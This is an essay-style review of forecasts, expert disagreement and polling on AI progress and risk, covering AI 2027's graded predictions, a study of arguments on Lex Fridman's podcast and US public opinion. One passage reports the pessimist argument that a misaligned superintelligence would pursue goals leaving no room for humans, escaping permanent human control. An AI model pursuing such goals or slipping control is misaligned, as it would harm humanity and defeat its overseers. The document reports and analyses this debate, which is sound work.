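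*AI 2027* at first made the opposite mistake and predicted progress that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) calculated in February 2026 that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure the forecasters raised to 75 percent in July. By November they thought the scenario had been too slow in one respect, the speedup from AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. If that is right, the speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect an AI in 2027 that can replace a company's best human researchers, unless people deliberately slow down. METR's range ran from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so this conclusion depends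 on a very uncertain measurement.

Progress has also been uneven. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a 2025 forecasting contest with 413 entrants. AI improved faster than the entrants' combined forecast on a test of hacking skill, while public attention to AI grew more slowly than forecast. Two of the project's staff had predicted faster progress than occurred on a test of AI research tasks.

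The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, whose median member expects AI by 2040 to be comparable to a "technology of the century". The institute first reported one of the panel's results as a 23 percent probability that AI would follow its "rapid" scenario by 2030, but it had asked experts what share of the panel would later say that this scenario fitted best. It corrected the wording after a critic pointed out the difference. An expert might expect a quarter of the panel to call almost any outcome rapid, while thinking the chance of rapid progress itself is much lower or higher.

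Superforecasters have underestimated AI progress, which makes their forecasts of how fast AI will improve less credible. It is much weaker evidence against their extinction forecasts, because the skeptics of 2023 already expected AI to surpass humans and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. The institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their estimates of extinction risk, so their track records don't yet favor either side.

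### Where the arguments part

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used arguments that were already public, whereas the institute had to persuade people to argue for weeks. The study, which first appeared in December 2025, covers 491 episodes of Lex Fridman's long interview podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models independently extracted what each guest said about the effects of AI, and a third compared their results with the source and made the final decision.

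The models listed the premises behind each conclusion and sorted them into five types: facts about the present or past, forecasts, causal claims, value judgments and definitions. They then paired optimists with pessimists on the same subject and looked for incompatible premises. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling it would also settle another.

The study's comparison of Yann LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is a good example. LeCun concluded that catastrophic risks were manageable, Yampolskiy that permanent control of superintelligence was impossible. The models found seven conflicts between their arguments but only three roots:

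- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones
- whether the historical pattern, in which people find countermeasures to each new technology, applies to a disaster that allows no second chance

The other four conflicts, including whether designers can build obedience into AI, all depended on the first, which was about how gradually AI would improve. If the two men came to agree on that, most of their quarrel would disappear.

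Existential risk was the most polarized subject. Of 9,182 pairs of arguments on this subject, 82 percent had incompatible conclusions, compared with 37 percent of pairs about jobs. The table compares how common each type of premise was in the arguments with how often it was a root of disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: all premises | Existential risk: roots | Jobs: all premises | Jobs: roots |
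|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% | 33.8% | 7.5% |
| Value judgment | 16.6% | 11.1% | 15.8% | 6.7% |

Guests who disagreed about extinction mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do, and less often about what would be good or bad. A third debate, about AI and human relationships, had more disputes over values, since guests differed on whether a bond with a machine counts as a real relationship. But that debate was small, and the difference could be due to chance.

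The most common pessimistic argument about extinction, made by 12 guests, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no room for humans. Ten optimists argued that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Events since they spoke have weakened that argument more than another optimistic one, that AI has no evolved drive to harm people.

Koçak and colleagues describe the central dispute as design against emergence, or whether AI is an artifact its makers can predict or a process whose abilities and failures will surprise them. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, found a similar division by a different method, analyzing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducting 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified is whether AI comes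 from deliberate design or from abilities that emerge as systems grow. Another is whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

For about three-quarters of the conclusions, the models had to infer at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Two doctoral students checked 200 chains of reasoning, found nothing invented, and accepted 196 without reservation. But they were checking arguments extracted from summaries that the models had already written. Their approval doesn't show that the models correctly identified which disagreements were roots, the step that produced the main results.

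The types also overlap. The models classified Yampolskiy's claim that extinction allows no second chance as a fact, although it is true by definition. The paper's claim that opposing sides "rarely divide over current facts" is too strong, partly because of this overlap and partly because facts account for almost a fifth of the roots in the debate about extinction. The system also has no type for disputes about how much evidence a claim needs, such as Andreessen's complaint that the doomers offer no testable hypothesis and Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to probability estimates.

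The choice of material probably also reduces the role of values. Fridman's guests are mostly scientists and technologists, and the study compares their views on how dangerous AI is, not on whether governments should restrict it. Two people might agree on a 5 percent risk and still disagree about surveillance, future generations, or how many sick people can be left waiting for a cure. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues also found that beliefs about the world divided their participants more than morals did, so the software alone does not explain the result. However, they also studied forecasts of catastrophe rather than positions on regulation.

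### Estimates of tyranny and stagnation

Accelerationists could fairly ask for probabilities of the disasters they fear as well, including permanent tyranny, lasting stagnation and harm from regulation, so that readers could compare the risks directly. The researcher surveys don't provide these in a comparable form. In 2023, more than half of Grace and colleagues' respondents had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. The question measured concern rather than probability, and it covered temporary oppression as well as permanent tyranny. The economist Bryan Caplan has offered probabilities for permanent tyranny, such as 5 percent over a thousand years, but these are one person's guesses and predate modern AI.

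Experts who worry about tyranny often see the companies and governments that build AI as the source of the danger. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid AI progress out of public view. Twenty of the researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Some thought that particular remedies might be worse than the problem, which is the accelerationists' central claim, but they did not quantify this.

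Specialists seem to think that the world government Peter Thiel fears is unlikely in the near future. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts about AI in 2035, more than 80 percent expected its governance to be fragmented. Only 5 percent expected domestic regulators and courts to keep up with AI. These answers suggest that weak control is more likely than excessive control over the next decade, but they don't rule out a world government later.

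### What the public says

Large majorities of Americans now tell pollsters that AI worries them. In a poll reported by the Associated Press in October, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent said "about right" and 8 percent said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China, the goal that President Trump emphasizes.

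SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov poll of 1,770 adults. Fifty-three percent said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought humans were likely to lose control of AI. These answers can't be compared with the researchers' estimates, because "somewhat likely" could mean 10 percent to one person and 60 percent to another, and the question as reported had no time limit. In the same poll, 85 percent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

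Support for restrictions depends on the options pollsters offer. In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The same month, the progressive polling firm Data for Progress described Sanders and Casar's bill to more than 1,300 likely voters. Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. A person could give both answers without contradiction, because the ban would not cover weaker AI. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll by a group that favors regulation, found 86 percent support for a guaranteed off switch. Only 16 percent wanted federal law to override state AI laws, the least popular proposal in the poll.

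People readily support safeguards when the question mentions no trade-off. The Associated Press poll let people call every goal important, and most rated both economic growth and human control highly. To measure how firmly the public prefers caution, a pollster would have to offer a choice, such as a two-year slowdown that also delays new medicines by two years. The same poll suggests why these worries have had little effect on how people choose between candidates. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better.
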